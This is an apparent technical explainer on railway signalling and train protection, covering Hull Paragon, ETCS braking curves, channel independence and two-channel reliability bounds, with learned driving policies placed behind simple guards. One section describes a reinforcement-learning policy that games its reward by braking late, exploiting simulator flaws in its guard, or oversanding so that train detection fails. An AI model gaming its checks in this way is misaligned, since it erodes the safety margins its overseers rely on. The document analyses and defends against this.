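Two mechanisms were supposed to stop anyone moving the points in front of the departing train. While the train's signal was clear, the signal lever locked the points lever. Just before the points, a long locking bar lay beside the rail. The bar had to rise before the points could move, and it couldn't rise with wheels above it. As in the worked example, the first mechanism protected the train as it approached, and the second took over when it reached the bar.

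The handover failed because a signalman put the signal lever back while the train was still passing the signal. This broke the rules, but the interlocking allowed it, and moving the lever released the points. The front of the train hadn't yet reached the locking bar, so nothing held the points for about 1.9 seconds.

Another signalman was setting the route for the arriving train during those seconds. According to *The crash at Hull Paragon station in 1927* (Welford, 2016), the signalman needed to pull levers 96 and 97 but must have pulled 95 and 96. Lever 95 moved the points in front of the Scarborough train, which sent it onto the wrong track.

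This design could have passed a formal proof of the locking, because the rule "points stay locked while the signal lever is reversed" held throughout. But the designers had used the lever's position as evidence of where the train was, and it was poor evidence. No track circuits protected the layout. One between the signal and the locking bar would have kept the points locked whatever the signalmen did with their levers. The inspecting officer, Colonel J. W. Pringle, recommended one, and the railway installed it.

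In 1938 the railway replaced the station's two signal boxes and their 322 levers with a single box and a route-setting panel, but kept the compressed-air machinery that moved the points. According to *230 Routes In a Relay Interlocking*, published in *Railway Signaling* in October 1939, the new system had 101 track circuits of an improved type, and the engineers removed about 100 locking bars. Signallers could still move points individually in an emergency, but only when no conflicting route was set.

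### Requests and facts

At Hull, the signalman pulled a signal lever to request permission for a train to move. When he put the lever back, the interlocking treated this as proof that the train was safely past. The person making requests therefore also supplied one of the facts the interlocking used to decide on them, and a hurried signalman could get that fact wrong.

A fully track-circuited interlocking is a non-learned channel in the sense used here because the requester can only make requests. The protection is the same whether the requester is a signaller or a learned system that plans traffic. If a badly trained planner requests route B while route A is locked, the interlocking rejects the request however many times the planner repeats it, and the planner has no input through which it could report track 1 clear.

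A learned planner constrained by an interlocking can still choose poorly among safe moves. At Lenton, the signaller let the coal train go first because it might otherwise have had to wait behind two passenger trains. The interlocking would also have accepted the opposite order, and it would allow a learned planner to hold an express behind a coal train all morning.

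## How train protection enforces speed and stopping limits

At Lenton the interlocking kept the signal red, but the parcels train passed it anyway. Automatic train protection (ATP) guards against this with an on-board computer that enforces speed and stopping limits, whether a person or a machine is driving.

ETCS delivers the limit in more than one way. Level 1 sends movement authorities to the train through balises in the track. Level 2, which the journey below uses, sends them by radio. The rules for both are in the Subset-026 specification, and version 4.0.0 of it is now mandatory in the EU, according to *CCS TSI Appendix A*, a list kept by the EU Agency for Railways (ERA).

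### From a locked route to a movement authority

After the interlocking locks a route for an approaching train, the radio block centre, a central safety computer that covers all the trains in its area, receives the route and the state of the track sections (Railway News, *What is an RBC (Radio Block Centre)?*, 2025). The train reports its position to the centre by radio. The centre uses this information to calculate how far the train may run, then sends the train a movement authority.

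The train also needs a description of the track. *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* (Mentre, Pinte and Pottier, 2012) lists the relevant parts of an earlier version of Subset-026. Separate data packets carry the movement authority, the speed limits along the route, and the gradients. Where several speed limits overlap, such as those for the line, a curve and a bridge, the lowest applies.

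ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines the end of authority as the location to which the train may proceed and where its target speed is zero. The authority before that point consists of one or more sections, each of which can have a timer. When a timer runs out, the train loses that section from its authority, so an old permission can't stay valid indefinitely.

In *Movement Authorities*, Burns (2016) compares issuing an authority to forming a contract between the train and the interlocking. The interlocking has to keep the route locked, and the train has to stay within it.

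The signaller can also shorten a train's movement authority. Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026) covers dangers that the signalling doesn't detect, such as a rockfall reported by a driver or a separate sensor. The signaller identifies the trains heading for the danger and shortens their authorities so that they stop before it. This adds new information to the channel without changing the driving system, but it works only if the signaller acts quickly and the trains are far enough away to stop.

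### Finding the front of the train

The train works out how far it is from the end of its authority by measuring the distance it has travelled since the last group of balises. This measurement, called odometry, typically relies on counting wheel rotations. Wheels slip when the train accelerates and slide when it brakes, so the error in the measured distance grows until the train reaches the next balise.

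ETCS allows for the error by calculating the furthest position the front of the train could have reached, called the max safe front end. Suppose odometry can be wrong by 2% and the recorded position of the balise by 5 metres. When the odometer reads 3,000 metres, the front of the train may really be 3,065 metres past the balise. ETCS bases emergency braking on this furthest position, so a train with a more uncertain position has to brake earlier.

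If a balise were missing, the error would keep growing unnoticed. To prevent this, the trackside equipment can announce balise groups in advance, with the distance to each one. If the train doesn't read an announced group within the expected stretch of track, the on-board computer carries out the reaction specified in the announcement. A later section covers wrong or forged data.

### The last moment to brake

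The on-board computer uses the stopping point, speed and worst-case position to calculate the last moment at which the emergency brake would still stop the train in time. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the method.

The computer works backwards from the stopping point and calculates how fast the train could be going at each earlier point and still stop. The result is the emergency brake deceleration curve. At speed v and location d, the assumed deceleration is

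A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d)

The gradient term is negative downhill. The brake term is the deceleration that the railway can count on, which is well below what the brakes normally achieve. For a train with a fixed set of carriages it is

A_brake_safe = A_brake_emergency × K_dry × [K_wet + w × (1 − K_wet)]

Here A_brake_emergency is the nominal deceleration with all the brakes working. K_dry allows for worn or failed brake parts on dry rails, and K_wet for the loss of grip on wet ones. The infrastructure manager sets the weight w, and a value of 0 applies the full wet-rail reduction.

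One of ERA's examples is a three-coach passenger train running at 160 km/h down a 1% slope, with w = 0. In the middle of the ranges plotted for this train, the nominal deceleration is 1.25 m/s², K_dry is 0.72 and K_wet is 0.86. Their product is 0.77 m/s². The slope reduces this by about 0.1, to 0.68 m/s², a little over half the nominal deceleration.

How far K_dry is below 1 depends on how cautious the infrastructure manager wants to be. In this example the confidence level is 99.999999%, so no more than one emergency stop in 100 million should fall short of the assumed deceleration on dry rails.

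The computer has to act before the train reaches the braking curve, because the brakes take time to build up force (3.5 seconds in this example). Several times a second, it calculates where the train would meet the curve, assuming that the train keeps its present acceleration while the brakes build up and that its true speed is at the top of the range of measurement error. This gives the emergency brake intervention limit. If the train crosses that limit, ETCS cuts the traction power and applies the emergency brake.

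ETCS warns a human driver before it intervenes. The example train is 2,107 metres from the stopping point when the driver receives the indication to brake. ETCS allows the driver 9 seconds to respond, during which the train covers 400 metres. If the driver does nothing, the train then exceeds its permitted speed, and after another 4 seconds and 178 metres it reaches the intervention limit. That leaves 1,529 metres for emergency braking.

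If the stopping point is 5,000 metres past the last balise, the emergency brake comes on when the max safe front end is 3,471 metres past that balise. With the error margins assumed above, the odometer would then read about 3,398 metres, so the uncertainty makes the brake come on about 73 metres earlier.

The table gives ERA's examples, all on a 1% downhill slope. The last column is calculated by taking off the driver's reaction time.

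| Train | Speed | From first indication to stop | From emergency intervention to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-speed passenger | 300 km/h | 7,513 m | 6,430 m |
| Three-coach passenger | 160 km/h | 2,107 m | 1,529 m |
| Freight, fast-acting brakes | 160 km/h | 2,961 m | 2,103 m |
| Freight, slow-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 2,189 m | 1,531 m |

The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) compares train protection to a parachute. Some older systems react only when a train passes a red signal, which ERA compares to the parachute opening too close to the ground.

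### How far to trust the calculation

The same inputs always give the same braking curve. ERA publishes a tool, described on its *Braking curves* page, that calculates in advance the distances the on-board computer will use, a calculation that is not possible for a learned driving policy.

The software is predictable but can still be hard to verify. Mentre and colleagues, who were choosing test cases for formal-methods tools, described braking curves as a big challenge for formal models. Other rules are much easier to state as properties to prove, such as their example that the brakes must always come on when a train running on sight exceeds the speed limit for that mode.

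The equipment's target is a failure rate of at most 1E-9 per hour, where a failure means not commanding the brakes when its inputs require it to. ERA warns against confusing this rate with the reliability of the brakes, which ETCS commands but doesn't control. A train with poor brakes still takes a long distance to stop, even when ETCS commands them correctly.

The calculation also depends on data about the train. A train with a fixed set of carriages has its braking data stored in advance. For a locomotive that pulls different wagons every day, the driver or another member of staff enters a figure for braking power relative to weight. The driver ETCS constrains may therefore supply some of the data it relies on, as the signalman at Hull did with the signal lever. If a learned system prepared the train as well as driving it, it could loosen its own limit by entering a wrong figure, so someone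 or something else would have to provide that figure.

A train that must start braking earlier needs more empty track ahead of it, so more cautious braking curves mean fewer trains fit on the line. *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour* (Marek and Bartholomeus, 2024) describes changes that bring the curves closer to how real trains brake. Some are already in the current specification, and others are proposals. One aim is to reduce the need for a release speed, a low speed at which ETCS lets a train approach the end of its authority where the braking curve would otherwise hold it back.

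### Why a train can't rely on what it can see

The stopping distance from a speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, is

d = vt + v²/2a

The first term is the distance the train covers during the delay. The second is the distance it covers while braking steadily from v to zero, which is its average speed, v/2, multiplied by its stopping time, v/a seconds.

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s), with a delay of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², covers 133 metres before it starts to slow and 1,411 metres while braking. The total of about 1,540 metres is within 1% of ERA's more detailed figure for the three-coach train.

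The Dutch test train described earlier detected other trains at 70 to 90 metres, about one-seventeenth of that distance at best. It was designed for slow movements at the edge of the network, so a main-line system should do better. Solving the formula for v shows how much better it would have to be:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

| Distance at which the hazard is detected | Highest speed from which the train can stop |
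| --- | --- |
| 90 m | 34 km/h |
| 250 m | 60 km/h |
| 500 m | 88 km/h |
| 1,000 m | 127 km/h |
| 2,000 m | 183 km/h |

Each extra metre of range allows a smaller increase in speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Better brakes would help, but not enough. Even with a delay of only 1 second and a deceleration of 1.2 m/s², a train at 160 km/h would need 867 metres to stop.

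Hillsides also block a sensor's view of the track ahead. On a curve of radius R, with an obstruction at distance m from the centre of the track, the longest line of sight along the track is about √(8Rm). If the radius is 1,500 metres and the wall of a cutting stands 5 metres from the centre line, the line of sight is 245 metres. That is enough to stop from just under 60 km/h, however good the camera and the model behind it are. Tunnels, bridges, fog and the crest of a hill also limit how far ahead a sensor can see.

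Lineside signals solved the same problem for human drivers. A warning signal stands at least a braking distance before the stop signal, so a driver can start braking for a train that is still out of sight. Its position suits one type of train, so trains with weaker brakes have to run more slowly. ERA points out that under ETCS, each train can instead run at the line speed and starts braking at a point that suits its own brakes.

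At low speed, a driver can rely on sight to stop in time. ETCS has an On Sight mode for when a train has a movement authority but another train may be standing on the track ahead. The driver must then go slowly enough to stop short of anything that appears. A learned perception system could take over that task if it were reliable enough. But when the train's stopping distance exceeds the system's range, better reliability would not let it replace the movement authority, because the information it needs isn't yet in view.

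This argument applies to hazards that the signalling detects, chiefly other trains and points in the wrong position. A movement authority does not guarantee that the track is clear of people. For such hazards, a fast train has no outside channel to warn it and too little time to stop.

### Separating protection from driving

In ETCS's Automatic Driving mode, ATO controls traction and braking in place of the driver. Under ERA's definition, ETCS still gives full protection against overspeed and overrun. The two systems have separate specifications, Subset-026 for ETCS and Subset-125 for ATO, and a defined interface between them.

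This separation lets engineers build the driving software to a lower integrity level. If a fault makes ATO apply full power towards the end of the movement authority, the on-board ETCS computer measures the acceleration, brings the intervention limit forward to allow for it, and stops the train. It doesn't need to identify the cause, so it would respond the same way to a learned policy with a flaw from training or a driver who had fallen asleep. The limit holds for every possible sequence of driving commands, as a shield's does in reinforcement learning, provided the brakes work properly and the data are accurate.

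European designers have relied on this reasoning. According to Foreste and Viacava, the specification for automated trains assumes that the driving module needs only Basic Integrity, the least strict class. This assumption also keeps the module compatible with trains that still have a driver. Foreste and Viacava accept that ATP completely protects a train from overspeeding, and they treat it as fully independent of the driving module, but they could not conclude that Basic Integrity was suitable. They warn that the design may have to change.

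Automatic train protection (ATP) can lower the safety requirement on the driving module only for failures that lead to overspeed or overrun. Each of the module's other failure modes needs its own barrier or a stricter requirement. The barriers on today's railway were also designed for trains with a driver, who may have provided part of the protection.

The risk also depends on how often the driving system triggers the emergency brake. In ERA's passenger example, up to one emergency stop in 100 million may be weaker than the braking curve assumes. If ATO triggered an emergency stop once every 1,000 hours, weak stops would occur at a rate of up to 1E-11 an hour. If it triggered one every hour, the rate would be up to 1E-8, ten times the 1E-9 that European rules allow for failures that could kill many people. Most weak stops would cause no accident, since the shortfall may be small and there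 is often some clear track beyond the end of the authority. But a policy that constantly relies on emergency braking uses up the safety margin that justified building it to a lower standard.

### What the limit leaves open

If ETCS, its data and the brakes all work, the train won't exceed its speed limit by more than a set margin or run past the protected stopping point. This guarantee doesn't restrict what the driving system does within those limits.

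Even with ETCS enforcing speed and stopping limits, a learned driving policy can brake so sharply that passengers fall over, stop 30 metres short of the platform, or wait at a green signal long enough to disrupt the timetable. It can also approach every stopping point too fast and rely on ETCS to stop the train. ERA notes that frequent emergency braking can damage both the train and the track, which is why some trains have an additional limit that triggers the ordinary service brake first.

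Freight trials illustrate that a train kept within its speed and stopping limits is not necessarily driven well. DB Cargo reports in *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* that it ran ATO over ETCS on a heavily loaded freight train. The concept proved generally viable, but the automatic control of the train had weaknesses, and test drivers intervened because of safety and malfunction concerns. A long freight train is difficult to drive well, partly because its brakes respond slowly and its wagons push and pull on one another. The movement authority contains no instructions for handling these effects.

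A learned policy also has the most to offer within the speed and stopping limits. Europe's Rail's *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (2026) suggests using AI to improve the performance of automatic driving at GoA2, where a driver is on board. A policy could learn to save energy by coasting, or to reach a junction just as the train's route becomes free. If the policy learns badly, the train wastes electricity or arrives late, but ETCS still stops the train before the end of its movement authority.

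### Positive Train Control and moving blocks

The American counterpart to ETCS is Positive Train Control (PTC). US law defines it as a system that must prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches (points) in the wrong position (Athar et al.). By the end of 2020, PTC was operating on every route mile where federal law requires it.

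All four functions concern where a train may go and how fast. They suit a non-learned channel because dispatchers, track databases and switch detectors can supply the facts they need. They don't include preventing collisions with people or cars on the track. A learned driver would have much the same protection under PTC as under ETCS, and both would leave much the same gap for people and cars on the track.

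Many metros use communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains and trackside equipment continuously exchange data by radio. This allows moving blocks to replace fixed ones. A fixed block is a section of track with set ends, and a following train must be able to stop before the start of an occupied block. A moving block ends at the rear of the train in front and moves with it.

At 72 km/h, with the delay and deceleration used above, a train needs 346 metres to stop. If fixed blocks are 400 metres long and the train ahead has almost cleared one, the following train must stay up to 746 metres behind it. With moving blocks, 346 metres plus a margin is enough. This reduces the gap from 37 seconds to 17, before allowing for station stops.

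Moving blocks also change how the control system locates trains. A track circuit detects a train without needing a report from it, whereas a moving-block system can rely on each train to report its own position and on confirmation that no carriages have broken away. ERA's current definition of ETCS Level 2 also permits the use of train-reported positions to determine which parts of the track are occupied.

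A position report from one train therefore determines how far the next train may travel. If a learned model produced that report, perhaps by recognising landmarks in camera images, the model's errors would carry over into the movement authority of the train behind. That train's ATP could then work correctly and still enforce the wrong stopping point.

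## What makes two channels independent

Adding a guard can justify a lower standard for driving software. The calculation behind this multiplies the two channels' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the channels are independent. Engineers use "independent" for several different properties.

| Sense | What it requires | How a railway could lose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | No shared part, power supply or surroundings can disable both channels | One power surge damages the driving computer and the ATP computer |
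| Functional | A wrong output from one channel can't mislead the other | ATP accepts a speed reading from the driving software |
| Data source | The channels get their facts from different places | Both look up a speed limit in the same faulty table |
| Development team | Different people designed and built the channels | One engineer misreads a requirement and writes both programs |
| Statistical | A failure in one channel doesn't change the chance of a failure in the other | Fallen leaves make trains overrun their stopping points and also hide them from track circuits |

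Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities requires statistical independence. Engineers can check for the other kinds of independence by looking at drawings, wiring, data flows and staff lists. Those checks make statistical independence more plausible, but two channels can pass all of them and still tend to fail on the same occasions.

A guard needs to be independent of the system it guards, but the reverse matters less. As Foreste and Viacava describe, ATO receives speed limits from ETCS, calculates its own braking curves and sets its maximum speed within them. ATO therefore can't serve as a backup for ETCS, because a wrong limit in ETCS would affect both systems. ETCS can still guard ATO as long as none of its data comes from ATO.

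### What EN 50129 requires

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronics in railway signalling. The 2018 edition (NEN, 2018) makes independence a "mandatory precondition" wherever two items could cause a hazard by failing together.

At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the system must stay safe after any single hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. The standard allows three kinds of design:

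- In composite fail-safety, at least two items perform the function, and nothing less restrictive happens (such as a signal turning green) unless enough of them agree.
- In reactive fail-safety, one item performs the function, and a separate check detects any dangerous fault and forces a safe state in time.
- In inherent fail-safety, one item is enough because none of its credible failures is dangerous. A track-circuit relay comes close to this, since a loss of power makes it show "occupied".

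Composite and reactive designs both depend on independence, and the standard describes how they can lose it. A physical influence travels through a circuit board, a power supply, heat, vibration or electrical interference. A functional influence occurs when one item sends faulty data and another acts on it. The rules on physical influences fill several pages and cover details such as the insulation between transformer windings. The standard requires only that engineers define specific measures against functional influences case by case.

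A learned policy is more likely to mislead a guard than to short-circuit it, but the standard gives the least detail on misleading. Its independence rules also address random hardware faults, such as a component burning out, whereas an error learned in training is systematic and can recur under the same conditions on every train that runs the same software.

CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) replaces the 2018 edition, and countries have until the end of May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The new edition's list of significant changes includes cybersecurity, software tools and qualification tests, but not the independence rules.

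### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is one event that disables two supposedly separate channels. Its effect on the arithmetic is easiest to see with two identical computers that create a hazard only if both fail. NEN gives an approximate formula for such a pair:

rate of double failures ≈ rate A × rate B × time between tests

Suppose each computer fails dangerously 1E-5 times an hour, and an hourly test catches any failure and forces the system into a safe state. The formula gives 1E-5 × 1E-5 × 1, or 1E-10 double failures an hour, which is a tenth of the rate the strictest railway target allows.

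The beta factor, β, is the share of each computer's failures that come from a cause affecting both. If β is 2%, the computers fail together 0.02 × 1E-5 = 2E-7 times an hour. This is 2,000 times the rate from coincidence alone, and it lowers the pair from better than SIL 4 to SIL 2. Testing every minute wouldn't help, because both computers fail at once, leaving no time for a test to catch the first failure. β would have to be below one in 10,000 for the pair to reach 1E-9 failures an hour. Engineers usually choose β by judging how well a design separates its channels, and values of a few per cent are common for similar equipment.

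The beta factor suits pairs of similar devices, but a learned policy and an ATP computer fail for different reasons and at very different rates. A more useful figure is the probability that the ATP computer fails given that the policy has just failed.

Two channels can also be built on the same mistaken assumption. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier was in control, but that computer's faults included an inability to send commands to the pumps.

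The aircraft also had a separate device that measured fuel levels and generated a warning when they were low. But the warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed, so use of the device depended on the same flawed judgement of which computers were healthy. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

### Why separately written programs fail together

N-version programming is meant to achieve independence through separate development. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Researchers proposed it in 1978, but developing several versions was expensive.

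In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on only about 130 tests.

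In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the faults behind the failures. They doubted that small changes in how the teams worked, such as using different programming languages, would have prevented many of the joint failures.

The usual explanation for why separately developed versions fail together is that some demands are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two versions fails on 10% of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each version then fails on one demand in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one demand in a million. But both face the same demand, so they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times as often, even though neither team copied from the other.

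In general, the chance of a joint failure is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the failure probabilities of the two versions, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. In the example it is 0.000099, which is 99 times the product of the two failure probabilities.

Two versions are still better than one. In the example, the second version cuts failures by a factor of ten. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that diversity improves reliability on average, but nobody can say in advance how much it will improve a particular system.

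Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and that people have started experimenting with this. But if one model writes all the versions, they no longer come from separate teams, and the same misunderstanding can appear in every version.

The same reasoning applies to trained perception systems. Two companies may use different networks but train them on similar images that lack the same rare situations. Fog or a low sun can also make an object hard for both networks to recognise. These are reasons to expect a positive covariance between the networks' failures. They don't establish its size, so anyone who relies on a vote between learned detectors needs to measure how often the detectors fail together.

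A movement authority has different hard cases from a camera, such as wheel slide that distorts the distance measurement. Fog that obscures a camera's view has no effect on a balise. This difference is a better argument for independence than separate development teams, but there are exceptions, such as the leaves in the table above.

### When one channel may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, whose two channels can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim they were all correct. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

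The result uses four terms:

- A demand is an occasion on which the system must act to prevent harm.
- p_A is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- The simple channel, B, is perfect if its design will never cause it to miss a demand, however long it runs.
- p_B is the probability that B is not perfect.

The result is that the probability of both channels failing on a random demand is at most p_A × p_B. The argument takes four steps:

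1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. The developers settled whether B is perfect when they built it, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one demand therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect, and the two probabilities multiply.

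Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, illustrate step 4 with two urns. One contains every demand the system could receive, and the other contains every program B's developers could have produced. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because step 2 already assumes the worst possible correlation, in which an imperfect B fails on every demand where A fails.

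The argument also assumes nothing about how A works. A could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as testers can estimate how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby consider such estimates feasible down to about 1E-4 failures per demand with realistic tests. Confidence in B has to come from its simplicity, from proof and from failure-free testing. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of p_B between 1E-2 and 1E-4 are credible.

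Assessors also need to allow for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these, and assume that such a fault would make the system fail on every demand. With C = 1E-5, p_A = 1E-3 and p_B = 1E-2, the bound is

1E-5 + (1E-3 × 1E-2) = 2E-5

or one missed demand in 50,000.

If better engineering brought p_A and p_B down to 1E-4 each, their product would fall to 1E-8, but the total would still be about 1E-5, almost all of it from C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim less than 1E-5 for common-cause faults, so improving the channels can't bring the claimed total below that figure.

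### Doubts about the bound

Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two can be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the problem, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby use C to account for this effect too. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) calculates the worst-case result when the assessor can't specify the link.

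Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1E-5, and 95% confident that p_B is below 1E-2. Multiplying the two limits gives 1E-7. But the two 5% doubts could coincide, and in the worst case A would then always fail and B would be certain to be imperfect. The bound on the probability of system failure is therefore about 0.05, or one demand in 20.

The bound improves greatly if the assessor can rule out such extremes. If p_A is certainly no more than 1E-3 and p_B certainly no more than 0.1, the probability of system failure is at most 1E-5. Ruling out a very bad channel helps this assessor far more than lowering the optimistic estimate further.

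Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, whatever the written requirements say, anticipating the objection that a program can be perfect only relative to some specification. A proof that a program meets its specification is therefore only evidence of perfection, because the specification may be wrong, as the locking rule was at Hull Paragon. The theorem also leaves out hardware failures, and wrong input data can cause a failure even when the program has no faults.

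A simple guard can also act when it shouldn't. Either channel can force the safe state, so adding B adds a source of needless stops. These can happen at any time, while the rarity of demands limits how often one can be missed. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and add the results.

For example, suppose the system above meets one demand a year, and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault that makes it stop the train needlessly once a year. On average, B causes one needless stop in 100 years, but it reduces missed demands from about one in 1,000 years to one in 50,000. This is worthwhile if a missed demand is more than about ten times as bad as a needless stop, and on a train it is usually far worse than that. Littlewood and Rushby think the A340's designers may have restricted its fuel warning to avoid false alarms.

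Finally, testing can't distinguish a perfect program from one that fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, which means that B's failure probability is below some very small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

They give the example of a reactor that might make two demands a year for 50 years. With ε = 1E-4, the channel has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without failing, so it is practically perfect for this reactor. The same channel would not be good enough for a system that made a thousand demands a year.

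### A policy that leans on its guard

How often a reactor needs its protection system depends mostly on the plant, but a learned policy can change how often its train needs ATP. More demands on ATP mean more failures of ATP itself, as in the earlier calculation for weak emergency stops.

Suppose ATP fails on one demand in 10,000, and the train runs for 5,000 hours a year.

| Demands per year | Average time between missed demands | Missed demands per hour |
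| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 years | 2E-8 |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 2E-5 |

In a fleet of 100 trains, this is the difference between one missed demand in a century and ten a year, even though the guard is equally reliable in both cases.

A policy can come to rely on the guard even if neither has a design fault. Suppose developers tune the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator with ATP switched on. Braking late saves time, and ATP prevents the collisions that would otherwise lower the reward. If the reward depends only on punctuality and collisions, the highest-scoring policy may be one that brakes too late and lets ATP stop the train.

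Tuning can also change the kind of demand. The figure of one failure in 10,000 applies to a particular mix of situations. If ATP in the simulator has a flaw that lets trains run too fast in some situations, a policy that gets into those situations more often will arrive earlier and score better. Tuning then raises both the number of demands and the guard's failure rate.

A perfect guard would handle any number of demands in any mix. If p_B is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the guard has no design fault for the extra demands to expose. A guard known to fail on one demand in 10,000 would fail about three times in 30 years at a thousand demands a year. This is a strong reason to keep the guard simple enough to prove correct, even when a more complicated one would perform slightly better in tests.

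Developers can also discourage this reliance during training by penalising every ATP intervention as if it were an accident. They can test the policy in simulation with ATP switched off and count the accidents it causes. In service, the operator can record interventions and withdraw any software version that causes too many. Conventional ATO avoids most interventions by keeping the train's speed within the ETCS limits, and engineers could apply the same hand-written cap to a learned policy.

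### Sand and track circuits

A policy can also interfere with the channel's ability to detect trains. When rails are slippery, a train can drop sand in front of its wheels to improve their grip. But sand, like rust or fallen leaves, can insulate the wheels from the rails and cause a wrong-side failure, in which the track circuit shows the section as clear while the train is in it.

The interlocking could then let a second train into the section, with a movement authority that extends into occupied track. The first train's action would have disabled the protection against a collision between them.

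Foreste and Viacava's analysis for Europe's Rail includes a function called "Inhibit sanding", which compares the train's position with a stored list of zones where it must not drop sand. Its target is at most 1E-8 failures an hour, which is SIL 3. The figure comes from a French code of practice that allows sanding only when absolutely necessary, such as for emergency braking or starting a heavy train. Under the code, the driver of a locomotive running alone may use sand only in an emergency. A lone locomotive has few axles, so sand is more likely to insulate all of them at once.

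The analysis sets a target of 1E-5 an hour for the driving module's own handling of slippery rails, which is a thousand times less strict. If the module gets this wrong and the train goes too fast, ATP can still intervene. ATP can't protect against excessive sanding in the same way, because sanding interferes with the train detection that movement authorities depend on.

Training would tend to reward a learned policy for using too much sand, because sand helps its own train accelerate and stop. The danger falls mainly on other trains, which a simulator of a single train wouldn't include. Even if the developers added a penalty for sanding, they would have to show that the policy sanded wrongly no more than 1E-8 times an hour. It is easier to let the policy request sand and have a conventional function block the request inside a prohibited zone. That function needs the zone list and the train's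 position from sources that the policy can't alter.

The prohibition can't be absolute, because a train braking in an emergency may need the sand to stop in time. Axle counters, which need no current through the wheels, avoid most of this conflict.

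## Which hazards train protection covers and which it leaves

The limit on sanding is one of 39 entries in Foreste and Viacava's analysis of driverless trains. For each function of the automation, they calculated how often it can be allowed to fail, given the protection that the surrounding equipment provides. Their results therefore show, function by function, how much of the driving software's risk ATP removes.

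Foreste works for Hitachi Rail and Viacava for Swiss Federal Railways. Engineers from Alstom, CAF, Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and SNCF also analysed or reviewed functions. The document is deliverable D8.3 of R2DATO, a project in the Europe's Rail programme, and was last revised in December 2025.

It covers three software modules. The driving module controls traction, brakes and doors. The processing module reacts to incidents in place of the driver and attendant. The repository holds data about the route, timetable and train.

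### From a failure to a tolerable rate

The team took every output of every function through the same steps:

1. Suppose the output is missing, wrong, too early or too late, or appears when it shouldn't.
2. Trace the effect on the module, then on the train and the railway.
3. Set the starting rate by the worst accident that could follow.
4. Check whether an established technical standard already controls the hazard completely.
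5. If none does, relax the rate for any barriers outside the three modules.

For example, the driving module might request too much traction. If this makes the train go too fast, it could derail and kill many people, so the starting rate is 1E-9 failures an hour. The ETCS specifications already control overspeed completely, so this hazard adds no further requirement for the function. But the same fault could make the train lurch forward while passengers are boarding, and that hazard needs its own analysis.

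Any barrier the team credits becomes a requirement on its supplier. Some of these barriers are only proposals, so the final rates partly depend on equipment that nobody has yet agreed to build.

The analysis defines functions by their inputs and outputs, regardless of the technology that performs them. A trained network that opens the doors has to meet the same target as hand-written code, and testing alone can't show that a network meets the strictest targets. Analysing functions one at a time also suits conventional software better than trained networks, because if a single network performed several functions, one error could affect them all.

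Foreste and Viacava excluded perception and remote driving from their analysis, because other R2DATO teams are responsible for them, and sabotage, because they expected a separate cybersecurity analysis to cover it. They didn't know whether anyone had planned to combine the results. This matters a great deal for perception, because the processing module can react to a person on the track only if the perception system has detected that person.

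### What the driving software still has to guarantee

The table gives a selection of the final rates.

| Function | What a failure could cause | Tolerable failures per hour | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determine maximum authorised speed | The module sets the speed too high | No requirement | None |
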